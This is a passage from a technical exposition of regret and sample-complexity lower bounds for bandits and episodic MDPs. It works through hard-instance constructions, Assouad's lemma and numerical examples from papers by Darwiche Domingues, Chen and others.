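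However, the proof cannot control how often the learner pulls any one arm. A learner that pulls arm 3 in every round gets 10,000 results from arm 3 and has zero regret in instance 3, but it learns nothing about the other nine arms. The table shows what steps 1 and 2 imply for some ways of dividing the pulls among the arms under the reference, with ε = 0.01, A = 10 and T = 10,000. The calculation caps the bound on the good arm's share of pulls at 1.

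| Expected pulls under the reference | Good arm's share of pulls, averaged over the ten instances | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for each arm | at most 55% | at least 45 |
| 5,000 for one arm, about 556 for each of the others | at most 45% | at least 55 |
| 5,000 for each of two arms | at most 20% | at least 80 |
| 10,000 for one arm | at most 10% | at least 90 |

Pulling some arms more often helps in a few instances and hurts in the rest. Cauchy–Schwarz gives an inequality that holds however the learner divides its pulls, and the bound is smallest when it divides them equally.

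The order of the two distributions in the KL matters. With the reference first, all A comparisons use the same expected counts, which add up to T. With instance a first, the formula would contain $\mathbb E_a[N_a]$, which is close to T for every a if the learner is good. Those counts could add up to almost AT, and the argument would fail.

A shorter argument gives the same worst-case bound. The expected pulls under the reference add up to T, so some arm gets at most T/A of them, and applying steps 1 and 2 to that arm alone gives the expression in step 4. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, also change a single arm, and they set ε = ¼√(A/T), or 1/4 if there are fewer rounds than arms. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, that gap is about 0.008.

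The short proof chooses the instance based on the learner, and doesn't rule out that the learner does well on the other nine. The averaging proof bounds the Bayes risk from below, so the same uniform prior over the ten instances is hard for every learner. In the example, the regret on any instance is at most εT, or about 100, and the average is at least 45. Every learner therefore has a regret of at least 20 on at least four of the ten instances.

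*Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) controls the count by cutting the history short instead. The proof stops the record once the learner has pulled a certain group of arms m + 1 times, so the count cannot exceed m + 1. With a gap of $1/(4\sqrt{m+1})$, the KL between the two shortened histories is at most 1/32, so by Pinsker the TV is at most 1/8. Suppose that in the first instance the learner pulls the group at most m times with probability at least 1/2. Then it does so with probability at least 3/8 in the second instance, where only the arms in the group are optimal. If m is at most T/2, the learner spends at least half the rounds on suboptimal arms whenever this happens, so its regret in the second instance is at least 3/16 of the gap times T.

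### Bit strings with adaptive data

Assouad's lemma uses a product family, in which each of d bits sets the better choice at a separate place. This family has no reference instance to supply a common set of counts, so the proof has to derive them from the family.

Suppose that bit j affects only the observations from place j, and that the distributions of one such observation before and after flipping the bit have KL divergence κ in either direction. Let $N_j$ be the number of observations the learner takes at place j, T the total number of observations, and $\bar N_j$ the average of $\mathbb E_v[N_j]$ over all $2^d$ strings v. To apply the lemma, we need the TV distance between the mixtures $P_{j,0}$ and $P_{j,1}$.

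The KL between two mixtures is at most the average KL between their paired members, because KL is convex. By the formula for histories, the KL from the first mixture to the second is at most κ times the average count over strings with $v_j=0$. In the other direction it is at most κ times the average count over strings with $v_j=1$. As with the ten coins, the proof may use the smaller of the two, which is at most their mean, and that mean is exactly $\kappa\bar N_j$. Lee and colleagues prove this step as a separate lemma. With a loss of Δ per wrong bit, it gives

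$$\text{average loss}\ \ge\ \frac\Delta2\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(1-\sqrt{\tfrac12\kappa\bar N_j}\right)\ \ge\ \frac{d\Delta}2\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{\kappa T}{2d}}\right).$$

The second inequality holds because the counts add up to at most T for every string, and therefore also on average.

For the ten coins with 4,000 tosses in total, κ is 0.00125 and Δ is 0.025, so the formula gives the earlier bound of 0.0625. The cruder form of the lemma, which uses the largest TV between neighbours, fails here because it has to cover a learner that tosses one coin all 4,000 times. That learner does badly, since it has to guess the other nine coins, but the KL for the coin it tosses is 5. At that value, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives only 0.0004.

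Saad-Falcon, Ancelin and Romberg (2025), in *Global Convergence of Adaptive Sensing for Principal Eigenvector Estimation*, rely on the averaged form for this reason. Their learner looks for the direction in which d-dimensional data vary most, but it sees only two measurements of each data point. Each measurement gives the point's component along a direction the learner chooses. The hard family has $2^{d-1}$ members, one for each combination of slight leans, positive or negative, that the main direction can have along d − 1 coordinates.

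One measurement can involve many coordinates, so the proof counts energy instead of visits. Each measurement direction has length 1, so its squared components add up to 1, and t data points provide a total energy of at most 2t. The learner can put all of this energy into one coordinate, but the average over the d coordinates is only about 2t/d.

The resulting lower bound on the error is of order d²/t, and an algorithm that measures along its current estimate and along one random direction attains this rate. With complete data points the rate is d/t. If the learner has to fix its measurements in advance, the error is at least of order d³/t. Choosing the data adaptively therefore reduces the error by a factor of d in this problem, and the lower bound shows that it cannot do better.

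### A budget for judges

Developers often use language models to judge the answers of other language models. These judges differ in price, and each judge's grades are noisier on some answers than on others. Lee and colleagues ask how to spend a fixed budget B so that the estimated scores come as close as possible to the true ones. The learner sees all earlier grades before choosing the next answer to grade and the judge to grade it.

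Their hard family has one bit per answer. Bit k moves the true score of answer k up or down by $g_k$ and leaves the noise variances unchanged. Grades have to stay on a fixed scale, so the construction uses beta distributions, which are bounded. For one grade of answer k with variance σ², the KL divergence between the distributions under the two values of the bit is at most a constant times $g_k^2/\sigma^2$. Summed over grades, the KL for bit k is at most a constant times $g_k^2V_k$, where $V_k$ is the total precision of the learner's grades for answer k. To compute $V_k$, divide the average number of grades from each judge by that judge's variance and add the results over judges.

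The budget $B$ limits how much precision a learner can buy. Let $c_k$ be the smallest product of price and variance that any judge offers on answer $k$. One unit of precision on that answer costs at least $c_k$, so every learner satisfies $\sum_k c_kV_k\le B$, where $V_k$ is the precision it buys on answer $k$.

The gaps should not be equal here. Suppose there are two answers with $c_1=1$ and $c_2=16$, and the loss is the total squared error. The best plan spends a fifth of the budget $B$ on the first answer and four fifths on the second. This gives precisions of $0.2B$ and $0.05B$, for a total squared error of $5/B + 20/B = 25/B$. An even split would give $34/B$. Lee and colleagues set each gap to $1/(4\sqrt{V_k^*})$, where $V_k^*$ is the precision under the best plan, so the second answer gets twice the gap of the first.

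A learner may depart from the plan, but extra precision on one answer means less on another. For suitable weights $q_k$ that sum to 1, the budget implies that the weighted average of $V_k/V_k^*$ is at most 1. Lee and colleagues use the Bretagnolle–Huber version of the lemma, in which the chance of a wrong bit is at least ¼e^(−KL). The exponential function is convex, so the weighted average of these chances is at least a fixed constant. Every learner's error is therefore at least a constant times the error of the best plan. Lee and colleagues' algorithm first estimates the variances and then follows the plan, and its error matches this bound up to logarithmic factors when the budget is large.

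The same paper has a second lower bound that, for squared error, changes the score of only one answer at a time. For 100 equally difficult answers, the factor that depends on the number of answers is ten times as large in the bit-string bound on the length of the error vector, because the errors on all the answers add up. However, the bound from changing one answer at a time grows as the required confidence increases, while the bit-string bound doesn't. In the ordinary bandit the learner only has to find the best arm, so changing one arm at a time doesn't weaken the rate.

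### When nature draws the cases

In some problems the learner controls only part of the data it sees. *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments* (Li and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies experiments in which people with known characteristics arrive one at a time, and the experimenter uses the results so far to choose each person's treatment. In the paper's chain rule for the KL, the assignment rule cancels, as it does in the bandit formula. The distribution of people's characteristics also cancels, because it is the same in both instances.

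In the hard family, each person's characteristics are a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into m equal bins. In each bin, a bit sets the mean outcome of one treatment to +δ or −δ. The other treatments have mean 0 everywhere, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Neighbouring problems differ in the bit for one bin, and each observation of that treatment in that bin adds 2δ²/σ² to the KL divergence between them. On average, n/m of the n people fall into the bin, so the KL divergence is at most 2δ²n/(σ²m), even if the experimenter gives all of them that treatment.

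With 10,000 people, 50 bins and σ = 1, each bin gets 200 people on average. A gap of δ = 0.035 keeps the KL at most 0.49 for every pair of neighbours and every design, so the TV is below 1/2. Any rule for guessing the signs therefore gets more than a quarter of the 50 bins wrong on average over the family. The worst-pair form of Assouad's lemma is enough here because the experimenter cannot attract more people to a chosen bin.

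The bits can also determine something other than a mean, such as a variance. In Li and Simchi-Levi's second family, every mean is 0, and each bin's bit sets the variance of one treatment to 1 + δ or 1 − δ. The best design assigns more people to the noisier treatment, so an experimenter who cannot tell the variances apart cannot find that design. For small δ, the KL of one observation is again at most a constant times δ², and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

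## Hiding one good action in an MDP

A bandit with A arms has only A places to hide a good arm, but an MDP has many more places because an action can be good in one state at one step and ordinary everywhere else. In the construction of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, one combination of step, state and action is slightly better than all the others, and the learner has to find it. There are on the order of HSA combinations, and the reward for finding the right one is proportional to H, which leads to a regret lower bound of order √(H³SAK). The same family also gives a lower bound on sample complexity.

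### The parts of the construction

Consider an example MDP with S = 24 states, A = 4 actions and H = 30 steps. Three of the states are a waiting state, a good state and a bad state. The other 21 form a tree in which each non-leaf node has four children, so there is one root, four nodes below it and 16 leaves. We write d for the number of levels in the tree and L for the number of leaves, so here d = 3 and L = 16.

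Every episode begins in the waiting state. One action keeps the learner there, and any other action sends it to the root. The learner may leave at any step from 1 to W, and at step W it must leave whatever it does. The waiting state lets the learner choose among W arrival times, and it costs the construction only one state. (As printed, the paper's rule also allows waiting at step W, so a learner could reach a leaf one step too late. The rest of the proof assumes that it leaves by step W.)

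Transitions inside the tree are deterministic. Action 1 leads to the first child, action 2 to the second, and so on. A learner that leaves the waiting state at step h reaches a leaf at step h + d. With four actions per state, it can reach any of the 16 leaves. The walk to a leaf takes about log S/log A steps. At least a quarter of all states are leaves, so the number of leaves is proportional to S.

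At a leaf, every action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 and otherwise to the bad state. Both states are absorbing, so the learner stays there until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only from step W + d + 1 onwards, and no other state gives any reward. With W = 10, the rewards run from step 14 to step 30, so reaching the good state gives a total reward of 17. In general, the total is m = H − W − d.

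Because the rewards start late, a learner loses nothing by waiting. It collects the same total reward of 17 whether it enters the good state at step 5 or step 14. If the rewards started immediately, each step of waiting would lose about half a unit of reward. That is more than the hidden action adds, as calculated below, so leaving immediately would be best in nearly every instance.

Because of the absorbing states, a single random transition decides the reward of the whole episode. Raising the probability of reaching the good state by ε raises the expected reward by 17ε, compared with ε in a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1.

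In the reference instance, all actions at all leaves are equally good. Each of the other instances has a hidden step h\*, leaf ℓ\* and action a\*. Taking a\* at ℓ\* at step h\* leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε. There are 10 possible arrival steps, 16 leaves and 4 actions, so the family has 640 instances besides the reference.

### Each episode pulls one arm

Whatever the learner does, in each episode it reaches exactly one leaf, at one step, and takes one action there. The problem is therefore a bandit with n = WLA arms, one for each (step, leaf, action) triple, where each arm gives reward m with some probability and 0 otherwise.

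The learner gets no other information about the hidden triple. Transitions in the waiting state and the tree are the same in all instances, so they add nothing to the KL divergence between the history distributions of two instances, and once the learner leaves the leaf, the state no longer changes. The learner may know everything about the design, including ε, except the hidden triple. The difficulty is in telling nearly identical coins apart, since navigating this MDP is easy.

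The previous section's bandit bound is of order √(nK) for n arms and K rounds. Multiplying the rewards by m makes the bound m√(nK). If W is about H/3, then m is of order H and n is of order HSA, so the bound becomes H√(HSAK) = √(H³SAK). Two of the three factors of H under the square root come from m, and the third comes from the number of steps at which the good action may be hidden.

### The regret bound

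We number the triples from 1 to n and write $N_i$ for the number of episodes, out of K, in which a given learner takes triple i. As before, $\mathbb E_i$ is the average under instance i, which hides triple i, and $\mathbb E_0$ is the average under the reference.

1. Compute the regret in one instance. An episode reaches the good state with probability 1/2, plus ε if the learner takes triple i. The optimal policy always takes it, so the regret is $m\varepsilon\,(K-\mathbb E_i[N_i])$.
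2. Average over the n instances. The learner takes one triple per episode, so the counts sum to exactly K, and the bandit proof carries over with n arms and K rounds. For any gap up to 1/4, the average regret is at least

$$m\varepsilon K\left(1-\frac1n-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2K}{n}}\right).$$

3. Choose the gap. As in the bandit, the best value is $\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\left(1-\frac1n\right)\sqrt{n/K}$, and the bound becomes

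$$\frac{m}{4\sqrt2}\left(1-\frac1n\right)^2\sqrt{nK}.$$

4. Choose the waiting time W = H/3. The theorem assumes that the tree has at most H/3 levels, so m is at least H/3. Since L ≥ S/4, n is at least HSA/12. Substituting both gives $\frac{1}{24\sqrt6}\left(1-\frac1n\right)^2\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

The smallest MDP that the theorem allows has n = 8, so the squared factor always exceeds 3/4. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues state the result with a constant half as large:

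$$\text{Regret}(K)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{48\sqrt6}\sqrt{H^3SAK}\qquad\text{for some instance, if }K\ge HSA.$$

The condition on K keeps the gap at or below 1/4. Having K ≥ 2n is enough for that, and 2n is at most two thirds of HSA.

For S = 24, A = 4, H = 30 and K = 1,000,000, the condition requires only 2,880 episodes. The square root is about 1.61 million, and dividing it by 48√6, about 117.6, shows that every learner has regret of at least about 13,700 on some instance.

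With the exact values from step 3, n = 640 and m = 17, the best gap is about 0.0089 and the bound is about 75,800. The final formula gives a bound 5.5 times smaller because it has to hold for every allowed S, A and H. It therefore uses 10 instead of 17 for the stake and 240 instead of 640 for the number of arms, and its constant is smaller by nearly a factor of two.

A learner that never took the hidden triple would have a regret of about 152,000, twice the bound. An optimal policy earns about 8.65 million over the same million episodes, so the unavoidable loss is a little under 1% of the achievable reward, or about 0.076 per episode on average.

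A longer waiting window gives more places to hide the good action but leaves fewer steps that give reward. The table shows the bound from step 3 for different windows in the example.

| Window W | Number of triples n | Value of the good state m | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 26 | 35,600 |
| 5 | 320 | 22 | 69,100 |
| 9 | 576 | 18 | 76,100 |
| 10 | 640 | 17 | 75,800 |
| 15 | 960 | 12 | 65,600 |
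| 20 | 1,280 | 7 | 44,200 |

The bound is roughly proportional to (H − W − d)√W, which is largest at W = (H − d)/3. The simpler W = H/3 gives nearly the same bound, and setting W to any fixed fraction of H gives the same growth rate as long as the tree leaves enough steps for the rewards.

With fewer than 2n episodes, the best gap from step 3 can exceed 1/4. Setting ε = 1/4 in step 2 instead gives a regret of at least 3mK/32, which is proportional to HK. Chen and colleagues combine the two regimes into one bound for every K ≥ 1, a constant times the smaller of √(H³SAK) and HK. They also show that the MVP algorithm, which estimates the transition probabilities and plans with the estimates, attains this rate up to logarithmic factors.

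Darwiche Domingues and colleagues also mistakenly list the Q-learning algorithm of Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), from *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, as matching the bound. The best regret that Jin and colleagues prove for Q-learning over K episodes is of order √(H⁴SAK), up to logarithms, which is a factor of √H above the lower bound, as they say themselves. The mistake probably comes from the letter T, which is the number of episodes in one paper and the total number of steps, HK, in the other.

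### When the tree does not fit

A full tree with A branches per node exists only for certain values of S, such as S = 24 when A = 4. For other values, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues build a balanced tree from half of the available states and use some of the others to bring all leaves to the same depth. They merge any remaining states into the good or bad state. The tree still has at least (S − 3)/8 leaves, so the lower bound weakens only by a constant factor.

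The requirement H ≥ 3d matters more. If the episodes are too short for the learner to cross the tree and still collect rewards, the proof has to use a smaller tree, and the factor S in the bound becomes the smaller of S and $A^{H/3-2}$. With four actions, the limit is 65,536 states for 30 steps but only 16 for 12 steps. States beyond the limit don't raise this particular bound.

### Finding a near-optimal policy

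For sample complexity, the learner decides when to stop. After τ episodes it outputs a policy whose value, in every MDP, must be less than ε below optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. In this part ε denotes that tolerance, and the gap at the hidden triple is 2ε/m.

The gap includes a factor of 2 so that an output policy is good enough exactly when it takes the hidden triple with probability p > 1/2, since it falls short by 2ε(1 − p). A policy takes a given triple with the same probability in every instance, because the instances agree on everything that happens before the learner acts at a leaf. Let $G_i$ be the event that the output policy takes triple i with probability above 1/2. At most one of these events can occur, since the probabilities of the triples sum to 1.

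The proof then runs as follows.

1. In instance i, the guarantee requires $G_i$ to have probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Under the reference, the probabilities of the n events sum to at most 1. On average, then, $G_i$ has a probability of at most 1/n there.
3. The KL between the reference and instance i is at most $\mathbb E_0[N_i]\cdot16\varepsilon^2/m^2$, where $N_i$ now counts visits up to the stopping time. It is also at least the KL between two coins, one for each probability of $G_i$. Writing $P_0(G_i)$ for the probability under the reference, this gives

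$$\mathbb E_0[N_i]\cdot\frac{16\varepsilon^2}{m^2}\ \ge\ \bigl(1-P_0(G_i)\bigr)\log\frac1\delta-\log2.$$

4. Sum over all n triples. The visits add up to τ, so

$$\mathbb E_0[\tau]\ \ge\ \frac{m^2}{16\varepsilon^2}\left[(n-1)\log\frac1\delta-n\log2\right].$$

5. For δ ≤ 1/16 the bracket is at least half of n log(1/δ). Substituting W = H/3 as before gives

$$\mathbb E_0[\tau]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{3456}\cdot\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta.$$

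Darwiche Domingues and colleagues also require ε ≤ H/24, so that the gap stays below 1/4.

In the example with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the gap is about 0.059. Step 4 requires about 106,000 episodes on average, or about 166 visits per triple, while the formula in step 5 gives only about 9,000 episodes.

This proof considers the n possible changes from the reference one at a time, without a prior, whereas the regret proof draws the instance at random and averages the loss. Each change forces a minimum number of visits in the reference, and these minimums add up because the learner can inspect only one triple per episode.

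The bound therefore holds in the reference instance, where every policy is optimal and so any output is correct. The learner is slow there because it must also be correct in the 640 other instances, and it cannot rule out triple i without visiting that triple often enough. A program that ignores its data and outputs a fixed policy would stop at once, but it would violate the guarantee in nearly all the other instances.

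The inequality in step 3 also gives the factor log(1/δ). The regret argument could not give this factor because it uses Pinsker's inequality, which also did not give it in the coin example.

Some papers count a learner's mistakes, meaning the episodes in which it plays a policy more than ε from optimal, without asking it to stop or output anything. For learners that play a deterministic policy in each episode, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues derive a lower bound on this count from the bound in step 5. If such a learner makes at most B mistakes with probability at least 1 − δ on every instance, we can run it for 2B + 1 episodes and output the policy it played most often, counting policies that lead to the same triple as one. In each instance with a hidden triple, only the policies that take it are close enough to optimal, so they fill the majority of episodes. This method therefore finds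 a near-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, so 2B + 1 must be at least the bound in step 5. It follows that every such learner makes more than about $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/(6912\,\varepsilon^2)$ mistakes with probability above δ on some instance.

### Why H³ becomes H² when the steps are alike

The construction relies on transition probabilities that may change from step to step, so the hidden action can be good at step 9, say, and ordinary at step 10. If the probabilities had to be the same at every step, an action that is good at a leaf would be good whenever the learner arrived there, and waiting would not add to the possibilities the learner must search.

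For this case, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues remove the waiting state, start each episode at the root, and make the good state rewarding from the beginning. The number of triples falls from WLA to LA, while the stake stays of order H. The regret bound becomes √(H²SAK), and the bound for finding a near-optimal policy becomes H²SA log(1/δ)/ε². In the example, the number of arms falls from 640 to 64 and the stake grows from 17 to 27, so the regret is at least about 37,000, roughly half the earlier figure.

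The extra factor of H arises because the learner must learn each step's transitions separately, so data from step 9 gives no information about step 10. An MDP with S states and step-dependent transitions is equivalent to one with HS states whose transitions do not depend on the step, and replacing S by HS in √(H²SAK) gives √(H³SAK). If the transitions are the same at every step, an algorithm can pool its data across steps, and its regret can be below the H³ rate. In this setting, UCBVI, which adds an uncertainty bonus to its value estimates, reaches the H² rate up to logarithmic factors given enough episodes. This is consistent with the larger lower bound, which is for a wider class of MDPs.

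*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) uses the tree without a waiting state for MDPs that never restart, where D limits the average time to travel between any two states. At one leaf, a hidden action leads to the good state with probability 2/D. The learner can stay in the good state and collect a reward of 1 per step, so its regret is at least the number of steps it spends in states with no reward.

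### What earlier work had left unproved

The √(H³SAK) rate dates from 2018, when Jin and colleagues stated it as a theorem but gave only the intuition, calling the full proof "an easy exercise" with known bandit techniques. Their sketch has two states and two actions and starts from a chain that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer built in 2010 for MDPs without episodes. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 0 gives none. From state 1, any action moves to state 0 with probability q. From state 0, the good action moves to state 1 with probability q + ε and the other action does so with probability q.

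Choosing the wrong action loses about ε/q of reward per step, and telling the two actions apart takes about q/ε² attempts from state 0. Jin and colleagues set q a little above 1/H, so the chain has time to settle within an episode. If the same action is good at every step, the learner can use all HK steps to identify it, so ε can be only about √(q/(HK)) and the regret is of order H√K. If each step of the episode has its own good action, the learner gets only about K attempts to identify each one. Then ε can be about √(q/K) and the regret is of order H√(HK), which is the √(H³SAK) rate for fixed S and A.

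This calculation does not work out how often a learner is in state 0 at a given step, or how much of the loss from a wrong action remains if the learner acts well afterward. It also leaves the extension to general S and A to the reader. As worded, the theorem chooses the MDP before the number of steps, but the sketch sets the gap according to the number of steps. A proof has to choose the number of steps first, because a fixed gap becomes easy to detect with enough steps.

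The construction of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues avoids these difficulties because each episode has one relevant toss, its result lasts until the episode ends, and the counts sum to exactly K. They say they knew of no precise proof even of the √(H²SAK) bound for episodic MDPs with identical steps. Researchers had inferred that bound from the 2010 result by treating H as the travel time.

Earlier papers had gone further on sample complexity. *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proved the H² bound for learners that output a deterministic policy, by placing many bandits side by side and applying an existing theorem to each. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) placed a separate bandit at every state and step, and required the learner to solve a constant fraction of them. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) stated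 the H³SA/ε² bound for step-dependent transitions, but it referred to the 2016 argument for the proof and asserted without proof that a logarithmic factor in 1/δ could be added. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues give a self-contained proof that includes this factor and covers randomised output policies and learners that choose when to stop.

### One change instead of many

The bandits in those earlier papers are independent of each other, and so are the good actions in Jin and colleagues' sketch. The family of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues is instead a single-change family, like the A bandits of the previous section, so any two instances with hidden triples differ at only two triples. The example has 10 arrival steps and 16 leaves, so there are 160 places where the learner may have to choose among four actions. An independent good action at each place would give 4¹⁶⁰ instances, or about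 2 × 10⁹⁶, instead of 640.

Assouad's lemma does not help here because mistakes at different places do not add up. In each episode, the learner either takes the hidden triple or loses mε in expectation. Not knowing the best action at the other 159 places adds no loss, so a learner that has found the triple has solved the whole MDP.

The regret is still large because the learner must divide its K episodes among all the places, and each mistake adds mε to the regret. If every step had its own good action, the learner could make several mistakes in each episode, but each would add less. Chen and colleagues prove the same √(H³SAK) rate with independent choices of this kind.

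## Hiding a separate optimal action in every state and step

In the product family of Chen and colleagues, every state-step pair has its own optimal action, and the proof adds up the losses from the learner's mistakes across pairs, as in Assouad's lemma. Each pair has A candidate actions, because with only two, a learner could ignore all the other actions and the bound would lose its factor of √A.

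### Staying in the state that pays

The building block has two states. State 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step, and state 0 gives none. Every episode starts in state 1. At each step, the learner's action sets the chance of falling into state 0, where the learner remains until the episode ends. With an ordinary action, this chance is 1/H. The best action lowers it to 1/H − ε₀/H², where ε₀ is between 0 and H/2 and sets the size of the gap.

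Under the prior, the best action at each of the $H$ steps is uniform over the $A$ actions and independent of the other steps, which gives $A^H$ instances. With 4 actions and 30 steps, that is about 10¹⁸ instances.

Chen and colleagues also fix the falling chance of action 1 at 1/H − ε₀/(2H²), halfway between the other two values, so it is the best action at any step where no other action has the full improvement. The case in which action 1 is best can then serve as the reference, because it differs from the case in which action i is best only in the effect of action i. The drawback is that a wrong action may lose only half the gap.

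### From wrong actions to regret

Let $\pi_h(a)$ be the probability that a policy takes action a in state 1 at step h, and let $a_h^\star$ be the best action there. The first part of the proof shows that

$$V^\star-V^\pi\ \ge\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\varepsilon_0(H-h)}{16H^2}\,\bigl(1-\pi_h(a_h^\star)\bigr).$$

1. A learner that is still in state 1 after step h can expect at least (H − h)/2 more reward, even if it takes ordinary actions from then on.
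2. A wrong action at step h raises the falling chance by at least ε₀/(2H²), so it costs at least ε₀(H − h)/(4H²).
3. This cost arises only if the learner has not already fallen. It survives each step with probability at least 1 − 1/H, so it is still in state 1 at step h with probability at least 1/4 whenever H ≥ 2.

The third step matters because a learner in state 0 cannot lose any more reward. Without the survival probability, the sum would count the same lost rewards several times.

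If the learner picks a wrong action with probability at least 1/3 at every step, the formula gives a loss of at least ε₀(H − 1)/(96H) per episode, which is at least ε₀/192.

### Each step is a bandit

To bound the probability of a wrong action at step h, we can tell the learner the best actions at all other steps. This can only help the learner, and it reduces the problem to a bandit with A arms. Whenever the learner is in state 1 at step h, its action produces one toss of a coin that comes up "fall" or "stay". Tosses at other steps contain no information about step h, and an episode in which the learner falls earlier produces no toss at step h. Before episode k, the learner therefore has at most k − 1 useful tosses.

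The calculation then follows the bandit proof, with one change. The earlier proof bounded the total number of pulls of the good arm, whereas Chen and colleagues bound the probability of choosing it in a single episode. For any learner, the probability of choosing action i when i is best exceeds the same probability under the reference by at most the TV between the two histories. One toss of action i has a KL of at most 4ε₀²/H³, and the expected tosses of all the actions add up to at most k − 1. By Pinsker's inequality and Cauchy–Schwarz, the probability of a wrong action, averaged over the A possible best actions, is at least

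$$1-\frac1A-\sqrt{\frac{2(A-1)\,\varepsilon_0^2\,(k-1)}{A^2H^3}}.$$

As long as k − 1 is at most AH³/(18ε₀²), this is at least 1/3 for every A ≥ 3, and at least 0.46 for A = 4. For A = 2 it could be as low as 0.26, so the theorem assumes at least three actions.

The number of tosses needed grows like H³ because the gap is so small. A loss of order ε₀ per episode is spread over H steps, and a fall at any step loses reward of order H, so the gap at each step is only of order ε₀/H². Rare falls help the learner because they lower the variance of each toss. For the same gap, a coin with a 1/30 chance of falling has almost eight times the KL of a fair coin. The variance of a toss is about 1/H, and the KL is roughly the squared gap, ε₀²/H⁴, divided by twice the variance, so it is of order ε₀²/H³.

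With the largest ε₀ that the condition on k allows, the regret is at least √(H³AK)/815 for two states, or HK/384 if ε₀ reaches its cap of H/2. The bound holds for each episode separately, so it also applies to a learner that only has to output a policy after K episodes. The expected shortfall of that policy is at least ε₀/192, so bringing it below ε takes on the order of H³A/ε² episodes. This bound does not grow with the required confidence, unlike the sample-complexity bound from the single-change family.

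### Copies that cannot inform one another

For S states, Chen and colleagues combine S/2 copies of the two-state MDP. Each episode starts in state 1 of a randomly chosen copy and stays in that copy. The prior draws the best action independently for each copy and step. With 24 states, 4 actions and 30 steps, there are 12 copies and 360 copy-step pairs, so the family has 4³⁶⁰ instances, about 10²¹⁷.

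The learner might still use data from copy 3 to do better in copy 5. The following argument rules this out.

1. Take any algorithm for the full MDP, and suppose that someone has access to copy 5 only.
2. This person draws best actions for the other eleven copies from the prior and simulates all the episodes that start there.
3. The algorithm's input then has the same distribution as in the full problem, so its average loss in copy 5 is also the same.
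4. The result is a randomised algorithm for the two-state problem, and the two-state bound applies to it with the number of episodes that started in copy 5.

This argument depends on averaging over the prior, since the simulator has no access to the real best actions in the other copies and can only draw them at random. It also requires the best actions to be independent across copies. If all copies shared the same best actions, the learner could pool its data, and the bound would no longer grow with S.

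The number of episodes that start in each copy is random, with mean 2K/S. Chen and colleagues set ε₀ small enough for the two-state bound to hold in any copy with up to 100K/S episodes, fifty times the mean. For K ≥ S/2, the copies that exceed this limit reduce the bound by only half a percent. For K < S/2, the proof counts only the copies that the learner visits exactly once, and the learner has no data about these copies when it acts in them. The expected number of such copies is at least K/4.

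With $\varepsilon_0=\min\{\sqrt{SAH^3/(1800K)},\,H/2\}$, the result is

$$\text{average regret}\ \ge\ c\,\min\bigl\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\ HK\bigr\}$$

for every K ≥ 1. The constant c is about 1/8,200 when K is at least S/2, and about 1/33,000 covers the remaining cases.

Chen and colleagues do not need the condition K ≥ HSA that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use, because they hold the gap at its largest value when K is small. The single-change proof can do the same. The product family also has no tree to cross, so the bound holds for any H ≥ 2, however many states there are.

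### Why this proof gives 197 and the other 13,700

In the running example, with S = 24, A = 4, H = 30 and a million episodes, ε₀ is about 0.038. The chance of falling is then 3.3333% for an ordinary action and 3.3291% for the best one. These chances are so close that even a learner that always took an ordinary action would have a regret of only about 10,000. The lower bound on regret is about 197, whereas the single-change formula gives about 13,700.

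Most of the difference comes from rounding. The proof allows for fifty times the expected number of visits to each copy and bounds the KL at nearly eight times its true value, and both choices make the gap smaller than necessary. The regret formula is also conservative because it must hold for every H ≥ 2.

A tighter calculation uses a reference in which all actions are ordinary, so that a wrong action costs the full gap g. In episode k, the expected number of earlier visits to any copy is 2(k − 1)/S. As with the ten coins, the proof can use this expected number directly and needs no safety margin. The average regret is then at least

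$$g\,W K\left(1-\frac1A-\frac23\sqrt{\frac{\kappa K}{SA}}\right),$$

where κ is the exact KL of one toss. The factor W adds up, over the steps, the chance of still being in state 1 times the expected reward afterwards, with ordinary actions throughout. For 30 steps it is 238. The best gap is about 0.0014, and the bound is about 123,000.

This gap is the right size because it makes the best action's advantage about as large as the noise. In one copy, the learner sees the first step about 83,000 times, or 21,000 times per action if it divides its visits evenly. An ordinary action then leads to about 694 falls, with a standard deviation of 26, and the best action leads to about 29 fewer. With the gap of Chen and colleagues, the best action would prevent less than one fall.

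The same refinements raise the best single-change figure from about 75,800 to about 160,000, so the two families are about equally hard in this example.

| | Single-change family | Product family |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 640 | about 10²¹⁷ |
| Choices that matter in one episode | 1 | up to 30 |
| Probability that the gap changes | 1/2 | 1/30 |
| Reward that depends on one choice | 17 | about 12 in mid-episode |
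| Best gap in the tighter calculation | 0.019 | 0.0014 |
| Bound from the published formula | 13,700 | 197 |
| Bound from the tighter calculation | 160,000 | 123,000 |

The two proofs obtain the factor H^{3/2} in different ways. In the single-change family, the learner cannot detect a gap of order √(HSA/K). Multiplying this gap by the single stake of order H gives √(H³SA/K) per episode.

In the product family, the learner gets a toss at most steps of every episode, so it divides its data at each step among only SA/2 pairs of copy and action. Because falls are rare, only gaps up to about √(SA/(HK)) stay hidden, which is H times smaller than when each episode has one choice. But each episode now has H choices, each with a reward of order H at stake, and multiplying the gap by both factors again gives √(H³SA/K).

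The proof could use a falling chance other than 1/H. The table shows the tighter bound in the example for several values.

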